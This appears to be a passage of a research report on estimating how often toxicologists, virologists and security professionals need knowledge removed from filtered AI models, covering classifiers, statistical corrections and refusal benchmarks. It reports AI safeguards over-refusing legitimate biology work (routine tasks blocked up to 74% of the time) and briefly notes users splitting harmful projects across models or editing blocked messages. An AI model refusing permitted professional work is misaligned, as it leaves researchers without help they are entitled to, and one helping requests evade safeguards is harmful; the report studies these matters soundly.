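Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, used the ATLAS data to study scientists. They isolated scientific work in three stages. A classifier first removed interactions that were educational or unrelated to work. They then kept only the detailed occupations where research is concentrated, and a second classifier separated science from other work in those occupations. This is the closest published equivalent to estimating $s_{\text{field}}$ and $s_{\text{prof}}$ together, because it tries to exclude both students and people asking out of curiosity.

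The paper also uses a list of scientific tasks that covers the subfields in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Those subfields include virology and toxicology, so Google may already have most of what it needs to count research use in both, though the paper's main findings concern scientists as a whole. A filter for research would also miss a poisons-unit doctor or a penetration tester, whose jobs involve dual-use knowledge but not necessarily research.

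OpenAI has a more direct way to establish who its users are, because its free plan for academic researchers requires applicants to verify their affiliation and describe their research. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists on this plan, or at least 275 each on average. They compared seven fields, including biology. If the scientists were split evenly, each field would have about 260 people, and probably only a handful of the biologists would be virologists.

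These scientists had to apply, so their numbers can't be used to estimate how common scientists are among ChatGPT's users. The same method could still help estimate the later factors of $G$. If a developer recruited 200 consenting virologists with verified affiliations, it could measure how often they needed dual-use knowledge and how often the model failed to provide it, without guessing anyone's profession from a conversation. It would still need a separate estimate of how many virologists use the service.

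A random sample of users would be a poor way to find such people. Anthropic's linked survey received 9,700 responses. If toxicologists were as rare among respondents as they are among the invented conversations, about two of those responses would be from toxicologists, and Anthropic would need around a million respondents to reach 200.

### What scientists ask for

The science studies also give some evidence about $s_{\text{need}}$, the share of professionals' conversations that require removed knowledge. Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions in Claude's chat and Cowork products and 48.1% of those in its coding tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic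 Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general chat models for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions within their own fields.

A filtered model could probably still do most of this work, so the invented need share of 30% may be too high for scientists as a group. But none of these studies reports the figure for virologists or toxicologists, who work much closer to the filtered material than a typical physicist or ecologist.

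Past use may also understate what these professionals would ask a model that answered freely. Anthropic began its study on August 2 and relaxed its biology classifier for Fable 5 the same month. Biologists whose questions had already been blocked may have stopped asking or taken them to another company's model. The data doesn't include sessions they never started, so a low share for dual-use topics could partly reflect the safeguards.

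A rare kind of request can still be important. Generating ideas and hypotheses made up only 4.2% of the chat and Cowork sessions in Anthropic's study. Yet the 528 scientists in its accompanying survey, who worked mainly in the life and health sciences, ranked it as the activity most important to their results.

### Checking an estimate against a head count

A developer that had produced its own estimate could compare it with the number of people in the profession. The expected share of messages from a profession is

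$$\text{share} = \frac{H \times a \times r}{U}$$

where $H$ is the number of people in the profession worldwide and $a$ is the proportion who use the service in a given week. $r$ is how many messages each of them sends relative to the average user, and $U$ is the service's total number of weekly users.

A similar check works for OpenAI's science figures. Its report cites a UNESCO estimate that about 0.1% of the world's population are scientists, or roughly 8 million people. The 1.3 million weekly users with advanced questions equal about 16% of that total, which is plausible, especially since some of these users are students and engineers. If OpenAI had reported 20 million such users, its classifier would almost certainly have been counting people who were not doing research.

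Suppose a service with 700 million weekly users attributed 0.02% of its messages to toxicologists, an invented figure. If toxicologists sent as many messages as everyone else, that share would require 140,000 of them to use the service each week. If they sent 3.5 times as many, like OpenAI's advanced science users, it would require 40,000. The developer could compare this number with professional registers and the membership of toxicology societies. If those sources suggested there were only 5,000 toxicologists, the estimate would be at least eight times too high, most likely because the classifier had counted students or worried parents as toxicologists. On a service with 70 million users, the same share would require only 4,000 toxicologists at the higher message rate, so it might be correct.

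The head count has to use the same definition of the profession as the classifier. A count based on the membership of a society of research toxicologists may leave out the emergency doctors and poison-centre nurses who ask many of the same questions. If the classifier includes them, a correct estimate could look several times too high.

The check is also fairly crude, because some professions use AI far more than others. People in computing jobs made up about 30% of Anthropic's survey respondents but only 4% of US employment, so an estimate of their share of respondents based only on employment would have been about an eighth of the actual figure. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists also account for a larger share of Gemini use than of employment. A head count can therefore reveal an estimate ten times too high, but probably not one twice too high. It is even less useful for finding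 estimates that are too low, because a large profession may make little use of a particular service.

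## Labelling queries by field, profession and purpose

Before counting a conversation, an analyst has to decide what field it concerns, whether the user works in that field, and whether the purpose is legitimate. The analyst can usually identify the field from the text and sometimes find clues to the profession, but can't determine the purpose from it. If the resulting estimate is ten times higher than the number of people in the field allows, the analyst has most likely counted the wrong people.

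### Writing down what counts as the field

A classifier needs a written definition of each category, because a broad word like "cybersecurity" leaves too much open to interpretation. Anthropic published a detailed scheme when it redeployed Claude Fable 5. The model's safety classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four classes, which Anthropic defines mainly by listing activities.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
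|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, testing industrial control systems | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
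| Benign use | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

The classes describe requests, so they are a poor guide to who is asking. In a single week, a penetration tester might fix a known flaw (benign), scan a client's public servers (low-risk), break into them (high-risk) and hide the intrusion from antivirus software (prohibited). Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the prohibited activities.

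The scheme could still help estimate $s_{\text{need}}$, a later factor of $G$. If a filter removed text about prohibited and high-risk activities, the share of security staff's conversations that fell into those two classes would be a rough estimate of $s_{\text{need}}$.

Even with long lists, some queries are hard to label. Anthropic classes reverse engineering malware as benign and debugging it as prohibited, but an analyst who asks why a captured sample keeps crashing on her test machine is arguably doing both. Anthropic also lists related topics that these classifiers do not cover, such as fraud, cheating in games and solving captchas. A toxicology scheme would need a similar list, which might include hangovers and "toxic" relationships.

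The scheme labels finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and low-risk if they could. As those models improve, the same request will move from high-risk to low-risk, and the high-risk share will fall even if security staff keep making the same requests. An analyst who wants to compare months has to fix the definition at the start, for example by naming the models that count as widely available.

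Counting the blocks these classifiers produce would also be a mistake, because the deployed thresholds would count a lot of ordinary IT work as dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifiers' written definitions are still useful for measurement.

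*How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), a study of conversations donated by users, applies OpenAI's 24 topics so that its results can be compared with OpenAI's, but warns that these categories reflect what the company considers important. For example, "Practical Guidance" does not distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. The study also labels its data with a model from OpenAI, the company whose product it is studying. The problem could be worse if a developer labelled conversations with its own filtered model, which might not recognise a toxin left out of its training data.

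The analyst must also decide how much of each conversation to label. The donated-conversation study labels topics from the first five exchanges. For another label, it classifies every user message and keeps the most common answer. Either rule could miss a single question about venom near the end of a long session, so for a rare field, counting a conversation if any message in it is about that field makes more sense.

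### Inferring a profession from the text

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to infer users' occupations from about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding tool. A classifier read each transcript and assigned the user to one of 23 broad occupational groups, using clues such as file names, vocabulary and documents the user mentioned. It was instructed not to treat writing code as evidence of being a programmer. If a lawyer built a script to check contracts for missing clauses, for example, the session counted as a lawyer's.

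The classifier had enough evidence to name an occupation in about 70% of sessions. The share is probably lower for ordinary chat, because a coding session often includes a folder of the user's files, while a question about snake venom may include only the question. If 70% also applied to the hypothetical toxicologists, 60 of their 200 conversations would have no label. The analyst could scale the count back up, but only by assuming that toxicologists reveal their jobs as often as other people do.

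The 23 groups are also much too broad. A research toxicologist would share a group with economists, and a hospital toxicologist would share one with dentists. The classifier could be asked for narrower occupations, but it would then have to tell a toxicologist from a pharmacologist using the same limited evidence.

Reading more of a user's history provides more clues. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a Microsoft study, gave a model all of a user's conversations and asked for a short profile, including the user's job or student status, field and level. A second prompt then classified individual conversations. The venom question might reveal nothing on its own, but the same user may have asked for help with a poisons-unit rota the week before. However, the model has to profile each person, even if researchers use only the aggregated results. The instructions also allowed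 "unclear" only for conversations that were uninterpretable or very general, which probably turned some weak guesses into labels.

Expertise may be easier to judge than employment. In the Claude Code study, a second classifier rated users from novice to expert at their task. It considered how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An emergency doctor who is not a toxicologist could score highly on a toxicology task, which is useful because she may need the same knowledge as one, but a skilled poisoner could also score highly.

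### Why tasks are a poor substitute for jobs

Analysts can label queries with O*NET's existing categories, but these describe tasks, not the people doing them. The economist David Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that educators using ChatGPT most commonly used it for documenting or recording information rather than for teaching.

Chin and Richmond (2026) measured the mismatch for OpenAI in *Work at the Frontier*. They matched more than 800,000 work-related messages from people whose ChatGPT Business accounts gave their role to O*NET activities, then compared each activity with the sender's occupation. They found that 61.5% of messages concerned generic tasks, such as writing emails, 21.8% concerned tasks from the sender's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned tasks from another occupation. Excluding the generic messages, 43.5% concerned another occupation's tasks.

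Guessing these users' jobs from their tasks would have been impossible for most messages and wrong for at least 43.5% of the rest, even with only eight broad groups, including engineering, law and marketing. Healthcare was not one of the groups, so the study has no direct figure for toxicologists. The mismatch would probably be larger for a narrow profession, because its members share many tasks with neighbouring professions.

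### Linking usage to what is known about the user

The alternatives to guessing all use information from outside the conversation. Chatterji and colleagues used a data clean room to study ChatGPT users by employment. According to HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, an outside company held the data, and the researchers could run only pre-approved, aggregated queries. A researcher might, for example, learn what share of messages from each occupation was about work without seeing any person's record. The clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University.

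This would give a much better label than a guess if the employment data are correct and list narrow job titles. An out-of-date record would label someone by a job they had left. The published results use broad groups such as management and business. For toxicologists, the developer would need at least 100 matches.

Employers' records are another source. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, linked ChatGPT Enterprise use to the job titles in companies' accounts. Their sample covered 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages. At the invented rate, about 3,500 of those messages would come from toxicologists. The researchers grouped the titles into broad classes, but a developer that kept the original titles could search for toxicologists. However, many users had no usable title, and the data leave out anything an employee asks through a personal account.

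In a survey, people can state their own profession. Anthropic linked answers to its Economic Index survey to usage from mid-May to early June 2026. It sampled up to 20 sessions per respondent and dropped anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. The five-session rule reduces noise, but it would exclude a toxicologist who consults Claude twice a month about unusual cases. Survey answers also describe the person rather than each conversation, so the analyst still needs a field label to separate the toxicologist's questions about venom from her holiday planning.

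The main obstacle is sample size. At the invented rate, only about two of the 9,700 would be toxicologists, and the survey behind Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) would have included about 16. Anthropic intends to run the linked survey every month, so a year of responses might include two dozen toxicologists if each month brought in new people. Recruiting toxicologists directly, with their consent, would be cheaper.

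Membership of a verification programme is probably the most trustworthy label, because someone has checked the applicant's affiliation. Few members would be impostors, although a laboratory's account might also serve its office staff. But many professionals will never apply, especially if the ordinary model meets most of their needs, so counting members' conversations gives only a minimum for the profession's usage.

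These sources work best together. The linked groups are too small or unusual for estimating how common toxicologists are, but researchers can use them to measure how often a text classifier recognises one.

### Why the text cannot settle purpose

Some purposes are fairly easy to label. The Economic Index divides conversations into work, coursework and personal use, and a request to explain question 4 of a problem set is plainly coursework. This label helps remove students from a count of professionals.

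Legitimacy is different because the facts that decide it are usually outside the conversation, a point Anthropic makes about its high-risk class. An exploit written for an authorised penetration test may be identical to one written for a criminal attack. They differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission, and that permission is in a contract that isn't shown to the model.

A user can also lie about the reason for a request or leave it out. Tamkin and colleagues note that someone could split a harmful project into requests to several models, each harmless on its own. Honest professionals rarely explain why they are asking. A toxicologist who asks what dose is lethal, for example, has no reason to add that she wants to prevent poisonings. A classifier that treated a stated good purpose as evidence of legitimacy would favour people who had learned to state one. A user whom the model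 has just refused also has an obvious motive to claim to be a doctor.

Undetected harmful intent probably has little effect on an estimate of demand. Suppose that one in 20 of the 200 toxicologists' conversations had a harmful purpose, which seems high. Removing them would lower the count to 190, a change much smaller than the likely error in identifying toxicologists, so the analyst could state an assumption about bad intent instead of trying to measure it. People falsely claiming to be toxicologists are a more serious problem for the count, but these are errors in the profession label, and outside records would catch most of them. Deciding whom to trust with the knowledge is much harder than estimating demand, since a single mistake could be disastrous.

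### What a small error rate does to a rare group

Suppose one classifier is used for the combined question of whether a conversation comes from a professional toxicologist. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it catches nine in ten true cases, and its specificity is 99.9%, so it correctly excludes 999 in every 1,000 other conversations. These figures are invented, and they would be excellent for such a difficult judgement.

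The sample of a million conversations contains 200 true cases, and the classifier flags 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,800, or about 1,000, so only 15% of the roughly 1,180 flagged conversations are true cases. Reporting the raw count would make the profession seem almost six times as common as it is. Specificity would have to reach about 99.98% for half of the flags to be correct.

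Nearly all of the false flags would come from pharmacology students, vets, crime novelists and parents of children who have eaten something from the garden, because their questions resemble toxicology queries. Specificity therefore depends on how many such people use the service. It could fall during exam season, when more students ask these questions, even if the classifier stayed the same.

### Correcting the count

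If the analyst knows the error rates, simple algebra can remove their effect. Let $\pi$ be the true prevalence, $p$ the share of conversations that the classifier flags, $Se$ its sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The flags consist of true cases it caught and outsiders it failed to leave out:

$$p = \pi \, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

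$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

With the invented figures, $p$ is 0.0011798, and the formula gives

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{0.0011798 + 0.999 - 1}{0.9 + 0.999 - 1} = \frac{0.0001798}{0.899} = 0.0002$$

The result, 200 per million, is correct. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, the share flagged and the share flagged by mistake, so a tiny error in the specificity changes the estimate greatly. The next table keeps the 1,180 flags and changes only the specificity the analyst assumes.

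| Assumed specificity (true value 99.90%) | Estimated toxicologists' conversations per million |
|---|---|
| 99.88% | −22 |
| 99.90% | 200 |
| 99.92% | 422 |
| 100% | 1,311 |

Overstating the specificity by 0.02 percentage points more than doubles the estimated number of conversations, and understating it by the same amount makes the estimate negative. Errors in sensitivity have a much smaller effect. An analyst who believed the sensitivity was 80% instead of 90% would estimate 225 conversations.

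Measuring specificity directly is hardly practical. To estimate it to within 0.02 percentage points with 95% confidence, the analyst would need to run the classifier on about 96,000 conversations known to come from other people. Even that precision would leave a range from zero to more than 400, as the table shows.

### Using expert labels well

Having experts read the conversations the classifier flagged takes less work. At two minutes each, 1,180 conversations would take one person about 40 hours. If the experts judged correctly, they would find the 180 true cases without needing to know the classifier's specificity.

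Experts can judge some labels from a query's text more reliably than others. A toxicologist can tell whether a question concerns toxicology, but not for certain whether another toxicologist asked it, so the profession label needs checking against survey answers, employment records or verified accounts. Neither expert judgement nor these sources can show conclusively whether the purpose is legitimate.

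The experts would also have to look for the 20 true cases that the classifier missed, scattered among nearly 999,000 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain 0.2 missed cases on average. About 82% of the time, the experts would find none and the estimate would be 180. If they found one, it would count as about 100 cases, and the estimate would rise to 280. The typical chance error, or standard error, would be about 45 conversations per million.

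This is a simple way of combining many machine labels with a few human ones. Newer methods generalise the idea. The best known is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. In its basic form, the analyst averages the machine's labels over all $N$ conversations, then adds the average difference between human and machine labels in a random sample of $n$:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

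Here $f$ is the machine's answer (1 or 0) and $y$ is the expert's. If the machine flags too many conversations, the second term is negative and lowers the total. The method requires only that the expert's labels be right and the sample be random. The machine can be inaccurate, and its error rates don't need to be known in advance.

Combining expert labels with a classifier's labels can save a lot of human labelling for common categories, but the basic version of this method would make the estimate for toxicologists less precise. With 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, expert labels alone would give a standard error of about 140 per million, which is already most of the true value. Adding this classifier's labels would raise the standard error to about 320 per million, because the false flags add more noise than the correct ones remove. Later versions of the method give the classifier less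 weight when it is unreliable, but here they would reduce the standard error by only about 7% compared with using expert labels alone.

Choosing which conversations the experts read helps much more. Reading every flagged conversation plus 10,000 of the others takes only 12% more labels than reading 10,000 at random, and it cuts the standard error from 140 to 45. The analyst could reduce the error further by having the experts read more of the conversations that the classifier nearly flagged, since the toxicologists it missed are probably concentrated there.

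### Why WildChat misled the pilot teams

All of these checks require someone to read conversations, which tools like Clio are designed to avoid. Researchers therefore often test their classifiers on WildChat, a public dataset. OpenAI's economists did this for the 2025 ChatGPT study, according to the Harvard Gazette. For an earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic ran two pilots on WildChat, labelled some of the data by hand and checked how closely the labellers agreed.

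This approach partly failed in the 2026 pilot with outside researchers. Anthropic (2026) explains that its own staff refine a question over weeks, but repeated privacy reviews made that impractical for the outside researchers. They instead tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Tamkin and colleagues had already found that WildChat includes many requests to write prompts for image generators.

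In the toxicologist example, such a mismatch could more than double the estimate. WildChat, which is full of stories and image prompts, probably has fewer pharmacology students and worried parents than Claude's traffic, so a toxicology classifier would have fewer chances to make mistakes there. It might score 99.92% on WildChat and 99.90% on Claude. Although these scores differ by only 0.02 percentage points, using the WildChat figure would raise the estimate from 200 conversations to 422.

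A developer could build a better test set from donated conversations. It could ask donors their occupation, which WildChat does not record, and recruit toxicologists to measure the classifier's sensitivity. It should also recruit people the classifier is most likely to mistake for toxicologists, such as pharmacology students and vets. But donors may withhold their most sensitive conversations, and the test set would overrepresent these similar groups compared with real traffic. The developer would still need to check a sample of flagged conversations from its own service, either with users' permission or through the few staff its privacy rules allow to read them.

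## Telling missing knowledge from refusals, blocks and ordinary errors

Suppose the analyst has found the hypothetical toxicologists' 200 conversations and knows that 60 of them need the removed knowledge. The last factor of $G$ is $s_{\text{gap}}$, the share of those 60 that fail because the model never learned something. Chat models also fail for many other reasons, and several of these are easier to detect than missing knowledge. A developer that counted only the obvious failures would mostly be counting refusals and blocks caused by its own safeguards.

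### What each kind of failure leaves behind

The toxicologist's question about how a snake toxin acts on nerve endings could go wrong in several ways.

| Failure | What the toxicologist gets | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, perhaps after answering part of the question | Wording that a reader can recognise |
| Block | An error message or a paused conversation | A code from the safety system |
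| Fallback | An answer from a less capable model | A notice and a label naming that model |
| Missing knowledge, admitted | A statement that the model does not know | Wording much like any other expression of doubt |
| Missing knowledge, not admitted | A confident, wrong account of the toxin | None |
| Ordinary error | A wrong answer from a model that did learn the facts | None |

Refusals and blocks are fairly easy to count. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI agents respond to sensitive biology tasks, found blocks by searching for each company's standard signal, such as the stop reason "refusal" that Anthropic's system returns. A language model then read the other transcripts and marked those in which the agent itself had declined. This step requires little knowledge of biology, because the model only has to detect that the agent declined the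 task.

Partial answers are harder to classify. *ABC-Bench* (2026), another biology benchmark, counts a missing or partial answer as a refusal only if the agent cites safety concerns. The rule is sensible, but a model that withholds a dangerous detail without giving a reason would look as if it had never learned it.

A block also hides whether the model could have answered correctly. Suppose a classifier blocks 40 of the 60 invented questions. The analyst can then look for knowledge gaps only in the other 20. These are probably the less sensitive questions, which a filtered model handles best, so the estimate of $s_{\text{gap}}$ would be too low.

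### What Fable 5's fallbacks measure

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its classifiers sent almost all biology queries to Claude Opus 4.8, along with requests that looked like hacking or attempts to copy the model's abilities. These rules were broad, but Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Five per cent of a million sessions is 50,000, over 800 times the 60 invented conversations in which a toxicologist needs the removed knowledge. Most people in a fallback count are therefore not the professionals the developer wants to know about.

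A fallback doesn't mean Fable 5 lacked the knowledge either, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic says the two perform about equally well in sessions without a fallback.

Biology fallbacks dropped 85% after the August rule change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the drop more narrowly, as 85% fewer interventions on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Virology and toxicology requests still fell back, so the update mainly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results and homework.

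Suppose that a million Fable 5 sessions contained 20,000 biology fallbacks before the update and 3,000 after it, and that the same 60 came from toxicologists each time (all figures are invented). The toxicologists' share of fallbacks would have risen from 0.3% to 2% even though they asked the same questions.

The cybersecurity figures have a similar problem. With Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic expected about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of the expected drop came from a policy change that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and vulnerability scanning of binaries still went to Opus models. A programmer checking her own code would therefore have noticed a much bigger improvement than a penetration tester would.

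Fable 5.2 came out in November with the same basic arrangement. The main changes are the 55% drop in blocked requests that Pogorelec reported and wider access to Mythos through Anthropic's expanded verification programmes for life sciences and security. If many virologists move to Mythos, Fable's fallback count will drop again even though they need the knowledge as much as before. The 5% figure comes from early data on Fable 5, and the current share is probably lower.

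Fallbacks are an unreliable count even of blocked requests. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back, so an hour of virology questions may produce only one fallback. If the user does switch back, the same question may trigger another fallback because it is still in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers also check files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback. An analyst should therefore count conversations with at least one fallback, separately for each classifier, since some classifiers guard against copying and have nothing to do with biology or hacking.

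The user may still get a good answer after a fallback, because Opus is a capable model. A bad answer reflects Opus's knowledge or reasoning and provides no evidence about Fable. Opus may also block the question. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and 5.5 redirect some higher-risk requests and block others. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5, so a virologist may have trouble with either model.

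Fallbacks do measure blocked demand. If a developer knew which users were toxicologists, the share of their conversations with a biology fallback would show how often they asked about subjects the classifier covers. That share could serve as a rough estimate of $s_{\text{need}}$ for a filter that removed the same subjects, though it would probably be somewhat too high because the classifiers' safety margin also catches harmless requests.

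### False alarms among legitimate requests

Such an estimate depends heavily on how many blocked requests are harmless. Tamkin and colleagues compared safety flags with a model's ratings of concern in each Clio cluster and found that the two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. A cluster with many flags and a low rating was likely to be a false alarm.

The false alarms included programming questions close to security and requests for help with CVs. CVs are full of personal details, so those requests may have looked like attempts to track somebody. A developer using the flags to count security professionals would therefore have included ordinary programmers and job seekers. The same classifiers also missed most of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, flagging only 31% of it.

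The comparison could be adapted by having a model or an expert rate whether each conversation needed the removed knowledge, rather than how concerning it was. The analyst would then look for clusters with many fallbacks and little need. However, Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's rating as the truth. If the word "toxin" wrongly raises the scores from both the rating model and the classifier, the scores will agree and the false alarm will go unnoticed.

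BioSecBench-Refusal avoids this by using tasks already known to be routine or hazardous. Fourteen experts wrote the 107 tasks. The 61 Routine tasks are adapted from published research and often contain alarming vocabulary, while the 46 Red-Team tasks sound ordinary but conceal a hazard in an attached file. One Routine task asks for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, which a laboratory might need to develop an antivenom. One Red-Team task asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence reveals that the protein is a toxin. A safeguard that reacts to words would probably block the antivenom task and allow the toxin task.

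Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times on each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. Refusal rates, including blocks, ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the Routine tasks, which were legitimate work, more often. Combinations that refused more of one group also tended to refuse more of the other (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the wording triggered refusals in both. Most refusals came from the companies' filters. For GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of Routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%.

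The range from 7% to 74% is the most useful result for an analyst counting demand. All 16 combinations received the same 61 Routine tasks, so demand was identical, but counts of refusals would have differed more than tenfold. The percentages shouldn't be applied to biologists' everyday use, because the experts chose tasks with the kind of language that sets off filters.

*RefusalBench* (2026) isolates the effect of the subject more strictly. Its prompts come in matched groups of three that differ only in the biological target and its risk class. If a model explains how to purify one protein but refuses to do so for another, the target must be the reason. Similar groups could help detect missing knowledge. If a model answers well about a harmless nerve protein but badly about a comparable toxin, a filter may have removed the relevant text from its training data, although the toxin could also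 be a harder subject.

### Admissions, complaints and abandoned conversations

After setting aside refusals and blocks, the analyst has to look for the remaining failures in the text of the conversations. A response that the model has no reliable information on a topic can be a sign that the filter removed it, but the same response may appear for a paper published last week or an obscure snake that nobody has studied, and an unfiltered model would also lack information about those. If the toxicologist gets this response about a toxin, the analyst can check whether the toxin is on the list of topics the filter removed.

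The larger problem is that a filtered model may not detect its own gaps. It may still have learned enough about nerves, snakes and proteins in general to produce a plausible guess at how the toxin works. Counting admissions therefore gives only a minimum for the number of gaps, and that minimum may be very low. The count would also rise if the developer trained the model to admit uncertainty more often, even if no more knowledge had been removed.

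Rephrasing is a weaker clue that the model lacked knowledge. A toxicologist might reword her question because the first answer was wrong or too long, or because she had left something out. With Fable 5, she might also be trying to get past a classifier, since Anthropic advises people to edit a blocked message before trying again. Many repeated questions about toxins may therefore come from blocks. The analyst can remove those that follow a fallback notice, but the rest would still have several possible explanations.

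Complaints show that something went wrong, but people often misjudge the cause. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, many users insisted it had become less intelligent. An outside testing company soon found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said it would notify users of every switch, so at least some users seem to have missed the notices or not understood them. A virologist in the same position could easily report that the model "knows nothing about viruses".

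The loudest complaints also tend to be about safeguards, because people notice a block at once but rarely complain about a wrong answer they believe. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who helped create the benchmark, on his work with leading models: "my daily experience is one of frustration". In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguards.

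Abandoned conversations are the least useful signal. A toxicologist who stops after one answer may have given up or found what she needed, and if her question was short and factual, she has little reason to write again either way. The pattern could even be the reverse of what an analyst would expect, because a good answer can prompt further questions. A long-term fall in toxicologists' use might be more informative, but it raises the separate problem of users who stop asking.

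### Task success and who can judge it

The January 2026 report of the Anthropic Economic Index uses a more direct measure. Anthropic had Claude judge whether it had succeeded at the task in each conversation in a sample from November 2025, most of which were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By this measure, Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks requiring a college degree and 70% of those requiring less than a high-school education.

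A failure rate of 34% for college-level tasks is high enough to obscure the effect of a filter. At that rate, an unfiltered model would fail in 68 of the hypothetical toxicologists' 200 conversations. If filtering added the 30 assumed gaps, missing knowledge would account for less than a third of the 98 failures. An analyst who counted every failure as a gap would overestimate the number of gaps more than threefold.

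A comparison over time would be better, because it would show a large drop in the toxicologists' success rate, from 66% to 51%, when the developer introduced the filtered model. But a new model usually differs from the old one in many other ways, and an improvement in general reasoning could offset part of the loss.

Success rates also depend on which tasks users choose to bring. Anthropic estimated that Claude succeeded half the time on API tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours and on Claude.ai tasks that would take about 19 hours. METR, which evaluates AI models, had put the figure for Sonnet 4.5 at about two hours using a fixed set of tasks. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to users breaking long tasks into steps and correcting Claude along the way, and partly to users bringing tasks they expect to work. If toxicologists learned to avoid questions about toxins, the measured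 success rate would recover even though the model still lacked the knowledge to answer them.

The choice of judge is a more basic difficulty. A filtered model can detect a refusal, but detecting a wrong account of a toxin requires knowledge that the filter removed from its training data. When it grades the toxicologist's conversation, it will probably record a success, because the answer is fluent and fits the rest of what the model learned, and the user follows it with a polite request for a ward note. The more completely a filter works, the fewer gaps such a judge will find. Asking it specifically whether any knowledge was missing wouldn't help, because its answer would be a guess, and facets that force an answer tend to produce false findings.

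A developer could instead use an unfiltered model as the judge, which would be much better, but a model that knows the subject can still make errors that only a specialist notices. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult scenarios. The model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small changes. These are ordinary errors, and a judge with the same weaknesses would probably miss them.

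The exercise also suggests that users' satisfaction is a poor guide to quality. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, yet no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants may still have been right that the model saved them a lot of time, which is a separate question from how good their reports were.

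Toxicologists are more likely than most people to catch a mistake about toxins, but they seldom need to ask about what they already know. A snakebite specialist who asks about a marine toxin is nearly a novice on that point, and a gap in the AI's knowledge is most likely to go unnoticed in questions like hers. She may discover the error in a textbook weeks later, but the record of the conversation will still look like a success.

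### Replaying queries through two models

An analyst can't tell from the original conversation what a better-informed model would have answered. The strongest design is therefore to run the same queries through two models that differ only in whether the developer filtered their training data, and have experts compare the answers. If the unfiltered model answers well and the filtered one fails, the missing training data is the most likely reason.

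Both models in the pair need the same architecture, the same amount of training text, and the same conversational training afterward. O'Brien and colleagues released such a pair with *Deep Ignorance*, and kept the amount of text equal by repeating some documents in the filtered models' training. But they left out the conversational training because their tests were single questions. An analyst would have to add it, and even then such small models would fail at many things a leading chat model can do. A developer would get a more relevant answer by training its own larger pair, but that would cost far more than the rest of the study.

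Next, the analyst has to turn off the safety classifiers for both models, because a block would hide the answer in the cases that matter most. The models may still refuse, and filtering might also change how often they do so, since a model with less knowledge of a poison may not recognise a question about it as dangerous. The analyst should therefore count refusals separately and leave them out of the comparison of knowledge.

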